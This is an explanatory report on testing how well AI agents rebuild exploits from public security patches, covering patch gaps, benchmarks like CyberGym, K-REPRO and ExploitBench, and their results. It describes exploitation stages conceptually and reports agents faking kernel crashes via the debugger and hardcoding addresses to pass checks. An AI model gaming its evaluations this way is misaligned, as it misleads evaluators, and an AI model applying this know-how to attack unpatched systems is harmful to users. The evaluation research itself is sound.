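# Rebuilding exploits from security patches as a test of AI hacking ability

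## Patched bugs, the patch gap and exploit chains

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the program's makers meant to prevent, such as read private files or run their own code on a victim's machine. An exploit is a program or input that uses a vulnerability to do this. Researchers now often test how well AI models can hack by giving them the public fix for a vulnerability in a browser or operating system and asking them to build an exploit that works on an unpatched copy of the software.

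A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about, so no fix exists and every user is exposed. It becomes an n-day (some writers say one-day) once the maintainers publish a fix or someone discloses the bug. The bug is then public, but it remains on every device that has not updated. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, written for the AI company Anthropic, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) attribute a large fraction of real-world harm to n-days and consider them in some ways more dangerous than zero-days, because the patch leads attackers to the bug.

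### What a fix gives away

Vendors publish a short advisory with each update, which lists the vulnerabilities it fixes but gives little detail about them. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026), the advisory for a Chrome update of 27 October, covers 52 security fixes. A typical entry gives a number in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities, a severity rating, the finder's name and a phrase such as "Memory corruption in FileSystem". Google may keep the full bug report closed until most users have the update. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) describes the same practice at Mozilla.

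The fix itself is harder to hide. Chrome and Firefox are largely open-source, so anyone can read the changed lines in the public code. Windows is not, but anyone can download its program files from before and after an update and compare them with specialised tools. Either comparison is called a patch diff. Maintainers tend to change as little as they can, which keeps the diff short. If the new version checks the length of a piece of text and the old version did not, the old version presumably fails on text that is too long. The diff does not show how an attacker could get such text to that part of the program from outside, or turn the failure into something useful to them.

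### From a bug to control of the machine

Web pages contain JavaScript code, which the browser runs in a component called the JavaScript engine (V8 in Chrome, SpiderMonkey in Firefox). Xiao and colleagues describe the engine as the most common way into a browser in real attacks. A page's code should be able to access only its own data, but a bug in the engine can break that rule, for instance when the engine keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it. At first, an attacker can usually use the bug only to crash the program. An input that does this is called a proof-of-concept crash, and it gives the attacker no control.

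The attacker then tries to tame the failure, so that the engine reads or writes memory at an address of the attacker's choice instead of crashing. A limited power of this kind is a primitive. With a primitive for reading and another for writing, an attacker can often make the program run new code, but several barriers still confine that code:

- **The engine sandbox.** V8 keeps the page's objects in a reserved region of memory and tries to stop corrupted ones from affecting anything outside it. This protects the rest of the process, meaning the running program of which the engine is a part.
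- **The process sandbox.** Browsers handle web content in separate processes with very few rights (Chrome calls them renderers). A renderer cannot simply open the user's files. It has to ask the more trusted main browser process, so this barrier protects the files and programs on the computer from a page that has taken over its renderer.
- **The operating system.** Code that has escaped the browser normally has the rights of the logged-in user. The system still protects other accounts, its own files and its core from that user.

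Escaping the process sandbox usually takes another flaw, in the main browser process or the operating system. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes one such flaw, which the company's AI agent found early that year. It let a compromised renderer make the browser read local files, and it had been in Chrome's code for more than 13 years.

The kernel is the core program of an operating system and manages memory, devices and permissions for everything else on the machine. An attacker who targets it can already run code on the machine, but only from a restricted account, perhaps after breaking in through the browser. Ordinary programs constantly ask the kernel to do things for them, and a malformed request can trigger a bug. The first result is again a crash, but now the whole machine goes down. With careful work, the attacker may be able to turn the crash into primitives. The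 attacker must also get past mitigations, which are defences that make a bug harder to exploit without removing it. One common mitigation places the kernel at a random memory address each time the machine starts, so even an attacker who can write anywhere in memory must first find a leak that reveals the kernel's address. An attacker who gets past the mitigations can go from the restricted account to full control of the system, which is called privilege escalation.

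Researchers use the word "chain" in two ways. Xiao and colleagues credit a model with a full chain when it builds several primitives from one Windows kernel bug and combines them to gain full privileges. Because all the primitives come from the same bug, one patch removes them all. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, uses the word for attacks that combine separate vulnerabilities. Its attacks on the most recent Firefox versions used one bug with a published fix and a second, unpublished bug to get past the browser's remaining protections.

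From here on, this report uses "full chain" only in the second sense, to mean exploits for several barriers joined into one attack, for example from a web page to control of the computer. An exploit that gains full privileges through one kernel bug is a privilege escalation, however many primitives it uses. A full chain is harder to build from patches alone, because the attacker needs a usable bug for each barrier at the same time, and the fixes published in a given week may not reveal them all.

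### Patch diffing before AI

People diffed patches by hand long before language models could help. *Automatic patch-based exploit generation*, a 2008 blog post from the security firm Errata Security, traces the practice to a change in how researchers disclosed bugs. They used to publish full details, often with a sample attack. When the industry turned against this, others began to recover the details from the patches. An early case was the bug behind Blaster, a worm that spread across Windows machines in 2003, whose discoverers kept the details to themselves. The post's author was writing detection rules for an intrusion-prevention product at the time and needed to know what an attack would look like. So the author's team compared the patched and unpatched files, built its own proof of concept and wrote the rules from that.

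In 2008 Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, asked whether a computer could do this work unaided. They defined the task exactly. Let P be the old program, P′ the patched one, and φ a rule that labels each run of a program safe or unsafe. The task is to find an input x such that

φ(P(x)) = unsafe and φ(P′(x)) = safe.

x causes harm on the old version but not on the new one. Xiao and colleagues use much the same condition to grade AI models.

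The 2008 method handled only patches that add a check on the input. Suppose a program takes a 32-bit number from the user, adds 2 and reserves that much memory. If the number is close to the 32-bit maximum, the sum wraps around to almost zero and the program reserves far too little memory. The patch adds a check that the sum is larger than the original number. Brumley and colleagues found new checks like this with an off-the-shelf diffing tool. Their software then derived a logical formula for the inputs that would reach the check and fail it, and used a solver to search for values that made the formula true. Each solution was a candidate exploit, which they tested by running it on the unpatched program.

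The method produced an exploit for each of the five Microsoft programs tested, usually within minutes and in the fastest case in under 30 seconds. The researchers knew of no public exploit for three of the five. No variant of the method worked on all five programs. Formulas built from one recorded run of the program worked on three, formulas covering many possible paths worked on two, and a mixture worked on four.

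The paper defined "exploit" broadly, as any input that breaks the safety rule. Four of the five initial exploits caused a crash or a freeze, and the fifth read files that a web server should have protected. For three of the crashes, the team later took control of the program, but only by repeating the attack until the program's memory happened to have the right layout.

Errata Security thought the paper overstated its case. Its post divides the job into five steps:

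1. Find the differences that matter.
2. Work out which values make the old code fail.
3. Get those values to the code from outside, in a correctly formed file or network message.
4. Turn the failure into running code.
5. Adapt the result to different versions of the target.

On this account, Brumley and colleagues had automated only the second step, which takes an expert the least time. This criticism is a little harsh, since several of their experiments started from a real web page or network message. But the complaint about the word "exploit" was fair, and it also applies to AI results, because a program that can produce crashes from patches may still be far from able to take control of the target.

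Brumley and colleagues concluded that "those who have received a patch should be considered armed with an exploit". Errata Security thought that when a major new vulnerability was patched, somebody probably had a working exploit within 24 hours.

### How long people needed

Other figures suggest a slower pace, though they time different things. Xiao and colleagues write that the WannaCry worm struck 59 days after Microsoft's fix in 2017, and that a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in networking equipment, took about two weeks to appear. The WannaCry figure is a poor guide to how long it takes to build an exploit from a patch, because the worm used an exploit, widely attributed to the US National Security Agency, that existed before the fix and leaked a month after it.

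The same paper reverses a result from a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant when it says that 16 of 25 n-days took a month or more to exploit. That analysis, *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020), examined 60 vulnerabilities from 2018 and 2019. Attackers first used 42% of them, or about 25, after the patch came out. They used 12% of the 60 within a week of the patch and another 15% within a month, so about 16 of the 25 were exploited within a month and only about nine took longer. These times are based on the first reported attack, and a working exploit may have existed well before then.

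Later counts are similar. According to CPO Magazine, attackers exploited 12% of the n-days exploited in 2023 within a day, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that of 11,079 published exploits with a CVE number, 14% appeared before the patch, 23% within a week after it and 50% within a month.

Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives an average time to exploit of 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, and Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates −7 days for the latest year. The average includes zero-days, which attackers use before any patch exists, so it can fall below zero even if no one has become faster at reading patches.

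Together, the figures suggest that a skilled team could sometimes turn a patch into an exploit in a day, but that few people had the skill and they never looked at most bugs. AI models can now do some of this work in hours.

### The patch gap as it stands in late 2026

The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users' devices. For an open-source browser, the gap starts when the fix appears in the public code. The vendor then has to ship a version containing the fix, and users have to install that version and restart the browser.

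Mozilla has shortened the first part twice this year. Until the spring, Firefox had a major version every four weeks, with one scheduled minor update (a "dot release") in between. Meehan (2026), in *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151*, announced a scheduled dot release in each of the three weeks between major versions, because finished fixes were waiting weeks to ship. In September Mozilla moved to a new major version every two weeks. Mozilla (2026) expected this to replace many, but not all, of the unpredictable dot releases, six of which had been needed for Firefox 152. According to MDN's *Firefox 160 release notes for developers (Stable)* (2026), Firefox 160 came out on 10 November, two weeks after version 159. A security dot release, 160.0.1, followed. The median wait between public fix and release was 19 days for the 18 Firefox patches that Xiao and colleagues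 studied. Those patches shipped in February and March, under the old four-week cycle, so the wait should now be shorter.

Chrome has also shortened its release cycle. *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle* (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026) dates the four-week cycle to 2021 and weekly security updates to 2023. The two-week cycle began with Chrome 153 on 8 September 2026. A fix that takes the ordinary route from the public code still typically needs weeks to reach the version most people run. Google therefore copies security fixes directly into that version, depending on their severity, and in July it was piloting two security updates a week. Users then add to the delay, because Chrome downloads updates in the background but normally applies them only on a restart, and people put restarts off.

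Microsoft does not publish the Windows source code, so for most bugs the gap opens on the day the update ships. Microsoft still ships updates on Patch Tuesday, the second Tuesday of the month, with exceptions for the most critical bugs and those already under attack. Businesses then roll the update out in stages. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's managed service, is probably one of the faster arrangements. Xiao and colleagues say it takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's enrolled devices and forces a restart only on day 11. Many organisations are slower. WindowsForum's *Microsoft’s 1,100-CVE Windows Update Exposes the Real Security Risk* (2026) reports, citing Microsoft, that fewer than half of a sample of enterprise devices had installed an update two weeks after release.

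There are also far more patches to install. Schneier's *Microsoft's Patching* (2026) noted a record of roughly 972 fixes due in September, up from 570 two months earlier, and attributed the rise to AI tools that find vulnerabilities. myITforum's *Patching under AI pressure* (2026) counted about 1,093 in November, the second month in a row above 1,000. Each fix protects the people who install it but also gives attackers another diff to read.

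### Why evaluators chose patched bugs

That supply of diffs is one reason the exercise appeals to people who test AI. They want to know how much damage a model could do in the patch gap, and the direct way to find out is to put it in the attacker's position on the day of a release. Many also want to estimate whether a model can find and exploit bugs that nobody knows about, which is harder to measure.

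Testing that ability directly is awkward. If a model searches a browser for zero-days and finds nothing, the evaluators cannot tell whether it missed a bug or there was none it could reasonably have found. If it succeeds, they have an exploit that works against every user until the vendor ships a fix. Ament and colleagues faced this second problem with the unpublished Firefox bug, which they reported to Mozilla.

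Evaluators who use a patched bug know that a flaw exists and roughly where it is. They can give the same bug to several models, repeat the trial as often as they like, and check each exploit against the old and new versions. They can also choose bugs by date. Xiao and colleagues used Windows bugs that dated from after the models' knowledge cutoffs, the dates beyond which a model's training data holds little or nothing. For Firefox, they used only fixes that had been public for at least 90 days, which gave users time to update. The exercise leaves out most of the search for bugs, because a model that starts from a patch already has a good idea of where to look.

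## What the agent is given: an advisory, a patch or a crash

A test on patched bugs leaves out some of the search for the bug, and how much depends on what the evaluators give the agent. An agent asked to rebuild an exploit may start from one line of an advisory, from the changed code with its developer's explanation, or from an input that already crashes the program. The same model can score very differently depending on which it gets.

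### From the code alone to a crashing input

Most of the useful material is in the commit, the record of a single change to a project's code. It contains the changed lines and the developer's message describing them. Many fixes also include a regression test, a short piece of code that recreates the conditions of the bug so that developers will notice if it comes back. The table is ordered from the least help to the most.

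| The agent starts with | What this usually settles | What the agent still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The code alone | Nothing | Find a bug, then everything below |
| Advisory text | The type of bug and the component | Find the faulty code |
| Diff of a compiled program | Which functions changed | Work out what the change means, without the original names and comments |
| Diff of the source code | Which lines changed, in readable form | Work out what goes wrong in the old version |
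| Commit message | What goes wrong, and sometimes when | Build an input that reaches the faulty code and triggers the bug |
| Regression test | An input close to one that triggers the bug | Adapt it to the real program |
| Crashing input | How to trigger the bug | Turn the crash into control |

The order is only approximate, and evaluators mix these materials. For Firefox, Xiao and colleagues gave their models the source diff but removed the regression test and withheld the advisory. For Windows, they supplied the compiled files, a diff of the functions and the advisory. The exploit stage of their Firefox test started from a working crash. *ExploitGym*, a benchmark of whether agents can turn vulnerabilities into working exploits, also concentrates on this stage.

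A patch's regression test can reveal nearly the whole exploit. In *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) describe a bug that makes the Python library sqlparse fail on heavily nested input. They gave their agents the patch but withheld the advisory, which contained a sample attack. The agents found the regression test in the patch and used it to write an exploit that closely resembled the withheld sample. Without the advisory, they needed only some extra time.

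An agent may need even less than an advisory to exploit a simple bug. In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, who maintains cohttp, a web library for the OCaml programming language, received a private report of a bug in the library. *Zehn Minuten vom Patch zum Angriff* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Madhavapeddy told an AI agent only to look at how the code handles file paths. In under a minute the agent had found several related problems and built an exploit that worked against a local server. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Madhavapeddy's conclusion that a rumour of a security issue now seems to be enough for attackers.

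About ten minutes after Madhavapeddy posted the fix for public review, the maintainer's web server logged requests probing for the same type of flaw. Automated scanners send such requests all the time, so this is weak evidence that anyone had read the fix. The agent's quick success is better evidence, though this type of bug often takes only a short exploit. It also isn't the kind of test this report covers, because no fix was public when the agent found the bug.

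### Starting from a description

In the best-known early test, now mainly of historical interest, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*) gave a simple GPT-4 agent the CVE descriptions of 15 known vulnerabilities, mostly in websites and web software. The agent, which had a terminal, a browser and web search, exploited 13 of them. Nine other language models and two vulnerability scanners exploited none. Without the descriptions, the GPT-4 agent exploited only one.

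In the 87% figure, a bug counts as exploited if any of five attempts worked. Single attempts succeeded 40% of the time. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 identified the right vulnerability for five bugs, a third of the total, but exploited only one of the five. The descriptions therefore probably helped with more than finding the vulnerability, although Fang and colleagues took the drop to 7% as a sign that GPT-4 was much better at exploiting vulnerabilities than at finding them.

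In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), the security researcher Chris Rohlf found public exploits for 11 of the vulnerabilities Fang and colleagues had tested. Most were only a few lines long, and the official database entries linked to them. The agent could search the web, so it may have looked them up. When Rohlf gave GPT-4 only the description of one of the bugs, it failed, because the description lacked a detail that the public exploits contained. Fang and colleagues had released no code, prompts or outputs, so nobody could check what the agent had done.

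They reported that GPT-4 exploited nine of the 11 bugs that became public after its knowledge cutoff. This makes it unlikely that the model remembered the answers from training, but the agent could still have found exploits by searching the web. If it did, removing the description also removed its search terms, and the fall from 87% to 7% shows little about how hard the bugs were to find. Later in 2024, the same group got better results without descriptions. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024), a planning agent directed several others against 14 vulnerabilities, and the team did up to 4.3 times as well as earlier agents.

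Ullah and colleagues tested their system, CVE-GENIE, on a much larger scale. It starts from a CVE entry and gathers the description, advisory, patch and old source code, where available. One group of agents rebuilds the vulnerable software, another writes the exploit, and a third writes a program that checks whether the exploit worked. CVE-GENIE reproduced 428 of 841 vulnerabilities published between June 2024 and May 2025, at an average cost of $2.77 each.

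CVE-GENIE reproduced 428 of the 841 vulnerabilities it was tested on. For 197 of the 428, the advisory already contained a sample attack, so the agents mainly had to get the old software running and repeat the attack. About 3% of the 841 were memory-safety bugs, the type that matters most in browsers and kernels. CVE-GENIE reproduced 3 of the 10 bugs in which a program uses memory after releasing it.

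### What the patch adds

CVE-GENIE also gives a rough idea of how much each document helps. Ullah and colleagues took 15 vulnerabilities that the system reliably reproduced with full information, then withheld parts of that information. The system reproduced 10 without the patch, 11 without the advisory and 9 with only the description. Agents without the patch searched unrelated code until their budget ran out, while those without the advisory mostly had trouble setting up the software or confirming that the exploit worked. Fifteen bugs are too few to show whether the patch or the advisory helps more, and the scores could only go down because the researchers had picked bugs the system could already reproduce.

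*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, contains 1,507 memory-safety and similar bugs in open-source C and C++ programs. The bugs come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs random inputs until they crash. The agent has to produce a proof of concept that crashes the old version of a program but not the patched one, a condition called differential grading.

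The benchmark has four levels of information. At level 0 the agent gets only the old code. Level 1, the standard test, adds a short description of the bug. Level 2 adds a stack trace, a list of the functions that were running when a known input crashed the program. At level 3 the agent also gets the patch diff and the patched code. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 at all four levels:

| Level | Material added | Bugs reproduced |
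|---|---|---|
| 0 | Old code only | 3.5% |
| 1 | Description | 9.4% |
| 2 | Stack trace | 13.1% |
| 3 | Patch and patched code | 17.1% |

Adding the patch raised the score by four percentage points, a relative increase of about 30%, but the agent already had the description and the stack trace. A patch on its own might help much more. The descriptions were more informative than most advisories. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write them from the commit messages, and they typically give the approximate location and cause of the bug. A Chrome advisory that reads "Memory corruption in FileSystem" gives much less detail.

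The 3.5% at level 0 understates how often the model could find any bug at all, because differential grading accepts only the bug that the patch fixed. An agent that found a different real bug in the same program scored nothing. All four figures are also old, since GPT-4.1 dates from 2025. The best result in the paper, by GPT-5 at level 1, was only 22%.

### K-REPRO: 100 bugs in the Linux kernel

*Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful study of what agents do with a patch. The team built a system called K-REPRO and tested it on Linux kernel bugs from KernelCTF, a Google programme that rewards researchers for demonstrating exploits against Linux. Every bug in the set is therefore known to be exploitable, which is not true of kernel CVEs in general. Of 116 cases, the team kept the 100 for which it could find the fix in the main Linux code and get the old kernel to start.

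K-REPRO receives only the identifier of the commit that fixed the bug. Conventional software then fetches the kernel as it stood one commit earlier, builds it and starts it in a virtual machine. The agent can search and read the source code, restart the machine from a saved state, run programs on it, and inspect the kernel's memory with a debugger, but it has no internet access. The agent is told to study the code, form a hypothesis about the bug and then test it. It writes a program, runs it, reads the kernel's output and revises the program until the kernel crashes or the agent gives up.

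The agents in K-REPRO only had to crash the kernel, so the results cover the early part of exploitation and not gaining privileges. The researchers built the kernel with a memory-error detector, which stops the machine as soon as a program misuses memory. Without it, some of the same errors would have gone unnoticed. The researchers at first counted any kernel crash as a success, then read the logs of the stronger model's successes to confirm that each crash came from the right bug. In four cases, the agents had used the debugger to change the kernel's memory or call its functions directly, which produced a fake crash, and the researchers counted these as failures.

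GPT-5.1 Codex Max, at its highest reasoning setting, reproduced 56 of the 100 bugs. It did about as well on bugs fixed after its knowledge cutoff (22 of 42) as on earlier ones (34 of 58). It averaged 19 minutes and $4.02 per bug, including failures, and no success took longer than 34 minutes. It reproduced 52 in a second run, and repeated runs on the remaining bugs brought the total to 64, after which further attempts added none. GPT-5.1 Codex, at a medium setting, reproduced 47.

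The best earlier tool for this job, SyzDirect, steers random inputs towards the changed code without using a language model. K-REPRO reproduced 57 of 85 bugs from SyzDirect's test set, taking an average of 17 minutes per success. The SyzDirect paper reported reproducing 42 of 100, at nearly 12 hours per success, even with ten runs allowed per bug. The two sets of bugs differ slightly because 15 of the old kernels would not build or start, but that could not explain such a difference in speed.

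#### Where the agents failed

Race conditions, which are bugs that appear only when two operations overlap in time in a particular way, were the hardest to reproduce. Even a program written correctly to trigger one may have to run many times before it succeeds. The stronger model reproduced 7 of the 24 race conditions and 49 of the 76 other bugs.

Pu and colleagues also separated spatial memory bugs, where the program reads or writes past the end of a piece of memory, from temporal ones, where it uses memory it has already released or releases the same memory twice. To understand a temporal bug, the agent has to track everything that happens to a piece of memory, often across distant parts of the code. Excluding race conditions, the stronger model reproduced 13 of 15 spatial bugs but only 36 of 60 temporal ones.

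The agents usually had little trouble reaching the relevant code. The stronger model set breakpoints, which pause the kernel at a chosen line, in 29 failed cases, and the kernel reached at least one breakpoint in each. Agents more often failed because they misunderstood the bug. The team examined 13 cases that had failed under every condition and had a public write-up. In eight, the agent misidentified the cause or only partly understood it. In two, it could not get the timing right for a race condition, and in the other three the test environment was at fault.

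In one of the eight, the patch misled the agent. Both the diff and the commit message concerned one kind of kernel object, so the agent concluded that the kernel was releasing that object too early. The published exploit corrupted a related object that appeared in neither the diff nor the message. The agent focused on the wrong object and never triggered the bug.

#### The commit message mattered more than the tools

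Pu and colleagues then repeated the whole test with one thing changed each time.

| Change | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 47 |
| Simpler instructions | 50 | 46 |
| No command-line tools for specific parts of the kernel | 46 | 50 |
| No debugger | 55 | 47 |
| No commit message | 39 | 36 |

Only the commit message clearly affected both models' results. Without it, the stronger model succeeded on 17 fewer bugs, nearly twice the gap between the two models. That drop is more than luck, because repeating the first run unchanged made a much smaller difference: the stronger model failed on 11 bugs it had succeeded on before and succeeded on seven it had failed on. Without the messages, those numbers were 23 and six.

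Most of the loss came from 79 commits whose messages acknowledged a bug without explaining how to trigger it, where the stronger model's successes fell from 44 to 29. Eight other messages gave concrete steps, and successes on those fell from six to four. Even a brief statement of what was wrong seems to have kept the agent from pursuing a mistaken idea.

The debugger made almost no difference because the agents mainly used it to confirm what they already believed. The effect of the command-line tools is less clear. Without them, the stronger model reproduced ten fewer bugs and the weaker one reproduced three more. Neither change was statistically significant, but with only 100 bugs, the test could easily miss a real loss of ten. The agents adapted by reading more source code and calling the kernel's functions from their own programs. In every version of the test, they could still run code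 on the vulnerable kernel and see whether it crashed, so the study does not show how they would manage without that feedback.

### When the fix is hard to recognise

In all these tests, the agent receives a patch that someone has already identified as a security fix. In practice, security fixes can be harder to recognise, sometimes because the developers don't want to draw attention to them.

In the K-REPRO set, 13 commits had messages that did not acknowledge any bug, and some of these presented the change as a simplification of the code. The stronger model reproduced six of the 13 with the message and six without it, compared with 50 of the other 87 when it had the messages. The bland messages thus gave the agent no help, but they did not stop it either. However, the agent knew from its instructions that the commit fixed a vulnerability. An attacker browsing the public code would not know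 that, so a disguise could still make the fix harder to spot. Once the attacker has picked out the commit, the task is the same as working from any other source diff.

A fix is harder to work from when it is bundled with unrelated changes, and these benchmarks mostly exclude such cases. Wang and colleagues dropped commits whose messages described more than one fix, and both CyberGym and K-REPRO compare the program immediately before and after a single commit. Attackers who compare two releases have to sort through everything that changed between them. Updates to closed-source software normally bundle changes because the vendor replaces whole program files. A short advisory may then be the best guide to which change matters.

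Bundling also weakens differential grading. Suppose an update fixes three bugs and the evaluators ask for an exploit of one. An exploit for either of the others would also work on the old version and fail on the new one. The evaluators then need to check which bug the agent used, or accept an exploit for any of the three. Accepting any of them is reasonable if they want to know what an attacker could do with the update, but it makes the test easier.

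The agent may also have to find the fixes itself, which researchers treat as a separate task. *Revisiting Vulnerability Patch Localization* (2025) distinguishes tracing the patch for a described vulnerability from spotting "silent" security patches, which have no description. *From LLMs to Agents* (2025) compares language models and agents at detecting security patches. Ament and colleagues included this step in an exploit test by having their agent choose which of Mozilla's unshipped fixes to work on.

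Attackers have also automated the rebuilding of exploits from patches. In November, Riley (2026) reported in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* on a system that did this without human involvement. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* that Google's researchers found it on an attacker's exposed server. The system monitored widely used web applications, and whenever one released a security fix, it compared the old and new code, wrote an exploit and launched it. Following announced updates is easier than spotting silent fixes, and it is often enough for an attacker when many users have not yet updated.

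When a test requires the agent to pick out the security fixes from other commits, a failure could mean that the agent overlooked the fix or that it could not exploit the vulnerability, so evaluators need to record which commits it picked. Picking the right commits may matter less to an attacker. In K-REPRO, failed attempts with the stronger model cost about $6 each. If attempts on harmless commits cost about the same, an attacker could try 1,000 commits for around $6,000 without first deciding which were security fixes.

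## What counts as success: from a crash to running code

CyberGym and K-REPRO require only a crash, which shows that an attacker can reach the bug. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that a crash does not show that the attacker could use the bug to do any harm. Some bugs can only crash the program. Sometimes the program crashes as a defence, shutting itself down because it has detected a state that should be impossible.

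Some dangerous bugs also don't easily cause a crash. Chrome's V8 engine contains compilers that turn JavaScript into machine code while a page is running, and a bug in one of them usually produces wrong code without an immediate memory error. Lee and Brumley (2026) found in *ExploitBench* that such bugs rarely caused a crash, even with a memory-error detector. In one of their runs, on a different type of bug, Claude Mythos Preview (a restricted Anthropic model from April 2026) could read and write part of the engine's memory before it first caused a crash.

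To test whether an agent can build an exploit, evaluators have to choose something an attacker would want and check that the agent got it.

### Checking a submission

Suppose evaluators give an agent the patch for a bug in a JavaScript engine and a machine running the unpatched version. A file on the machine holds a random string that only the administrator account can read. The agent has to write a script that takes over the engine and uses that control to fetch the string. This example is invented, but real benchmarks use similar checks.

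The agent's first script crashes the engine by using up all the memory. When the evaluators run it on the old version and the patched one, both crash, so differential grading rejects it. The evaluators also have to guard against faked crashes. A script could quit with the exit code of a crashed program, so Lee and Brumley blocked the command for doing that.

The second script crashes only the old engine. In CyberGym this would count as a success, but here it gets no credit because the agent hasn't produced the secret.

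The third script prints a secret that the agent found in a log file during testing and pasted into the script. When the evaluators rerun the script on a fresh copy of the machine with a new secret, it still prints the old one. A fresh copy also lacks any changes the agent made to its own machine, such as changes to file permissions. In K-REPRO, a rerun on a clean kernel without the debugger would have exposed the four fake crashes.

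The fourth script corrupts memory and fetches the new secret, but only on the first run. It relies on a memory address that the agent noted during testing, which is wrong once the evaluators restart the engine with a different memory layout. A real attacker faces the same problem when memory addresses are randomised. Agents often take this shortcut. Lee and Brumley counted 429 submissions with fixed addresses, none of which earned credit.

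The fifth script fetches a new secret every time. The evaluators now know that the agent can take over the engine, but it may have used a bug other than the patched one. If the script also works on the patched engine, it almost certainly uses a different bug. If the script fails there, they still can't be sure, because even a small patch can move parts of the program around and break an exploit for an unrelated bug. Someone has to read the agent's work and decide which bug the script uses. With hundreds of submissions, evaluators can give most of this job to another AI agent, the judge.

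### ExploitBench: 41 bugs and 16 capabilities

Lee and Brumley built ExploitBench from 41 patched bugs in V8. Brumley also led the 2008 study on generating exploits automatically from patches. For each bug, the agent gets the old source code, the patch, a short description and working copies of V8 from before and after the fix. If the patch came with a regression test, the agent gets that too. V8's usual defences, including the engine sandbox, stay on.

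The benchmark divides exploitation into 16 capabilities in five tiers, of which tier 5 is the easiest.

| Tier | What the agent has to show | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Its script runs the function and the lines that the patch changed | 2 |
| 4 | It triggers the bug, so that the old version misbehaves and the fixed one does not | 3 |
| 3 | It has primitives inside the engine sandbox, such as reading and writing the memory there | 4 |
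| 2 | It can read and write memory outside the sandbox, and find where parts of the program are | 5 |
| 1 | It can redirect the program and run its own code | 2 |

A program checks every capability, without a human or AI judge. To test whether an agent can read memory outside the sandbox, the program places a random number there, gives the agent's script the address and compares the script's answer with the number. To test whether the agent can run its own code, the program has the script rename the engine's main thread to a random string, which ordinary JavaScript cannot do.

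The grading program runs each submission three times with different memory layouts and gives credit only for what works all three times. An exploit that works 80% of the time would pass about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Agents can submit as often as they like and keep credit for every capability they have shown, so the rule is less strict in practice.

Each trial lasts up to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning and one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley limited turns because a limit on time or money would have favoured fast or cheap models. Each model had three trials per bug, and a capability counted if the model showed it in any of them.

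### The drop at the engine sandbox

Each of the nine models reached the patched code on at least 38 of the 41 bugs, which is unsurprising, since they had the patch. The table shows how many bugs some of the models got further on.

| Model | Triggered the bug | Primitives inside the sandbox | Access outside the sandbox | Ran own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
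| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Of the eight models then publicly available, only GPT-5.5 escaped the engine sandbox, and it did so on two bugs. Mythos Preview's largest drop also came at this step, from 35 bugs to 21. When it did escape, it nearly always went on to run its own code.

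Anthropic gives a higher figure for Mythos Preview, which ran its own code on 21 of 41 bugs. Cheng and colleagues reached this total by combining the original results with those from a second version of the test, in which the software sent the models automatic reminders, such as to keep going if they stopped early. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 bugs without the reminders and 16 with them, or 21 different bugs in total. The higher figure is therefore based on six attempts at each bug instead of three.

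The reminders also help to show whether the other models failed to escape the sandbox for lack of effort. With them, GPT-5.5 built primitives inside the sandbox on 22 bugs instead of 13, but it got outside on only one instead of two. Gemini 3.1 Pro built primitives inside the sandbox on only eight bugs with the reminders, down from 16, partly because connection errors ended more of its runs early. GPT-5.5 did run its own code on one bug when Lee and Brumley replaced their agent software with OpenAI's Codex.

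The researchers conclude that the public models lacked the reasoning to escape the sandbox, and that more turns would not have helped much. Runs got stuck with widely varying numbers of turns left, which supports this conclusion. The researchers also write that each step takes roughly ten times as many turns as the last, but their averages show much smaller increases. Among the runs that reached each stage, Mythos Preview took an average of 63 turns to reach the patched code, 139 to build its first primitive inside the sandbox and 206 to get outside it. The limit was 300 turns, so some of its failed runs may simply have been too slow.

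The type of bug mattered more for the weaker models. They did best on a type of bug in WebAssembly, a compact code format that browsers run alongside JavaScript. An agent only needs to follow a fairly small part of the engine to understand one of these bugs. Compiler bugs depend on several stages of the compiler and on when each one runs, and the public models built no primitives from them. Mythos Preview's 18 successes included both types.

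The known public exploits for one bug worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every time. Cheng and colleagues quote Lee, who had discussed the same plan with the original exploit's author. The two had dismissed it as too complex.

Even reaching the top tier does not give the agent control of the computer. Cheng and colleagues compare it to taking over one browser tab, which Chrome's process sandbox still separates from the rest of the machine. The agent also attacks a known version of V8, while a real attacker may have to guess the version.

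### ExploitGym: starting from a crash

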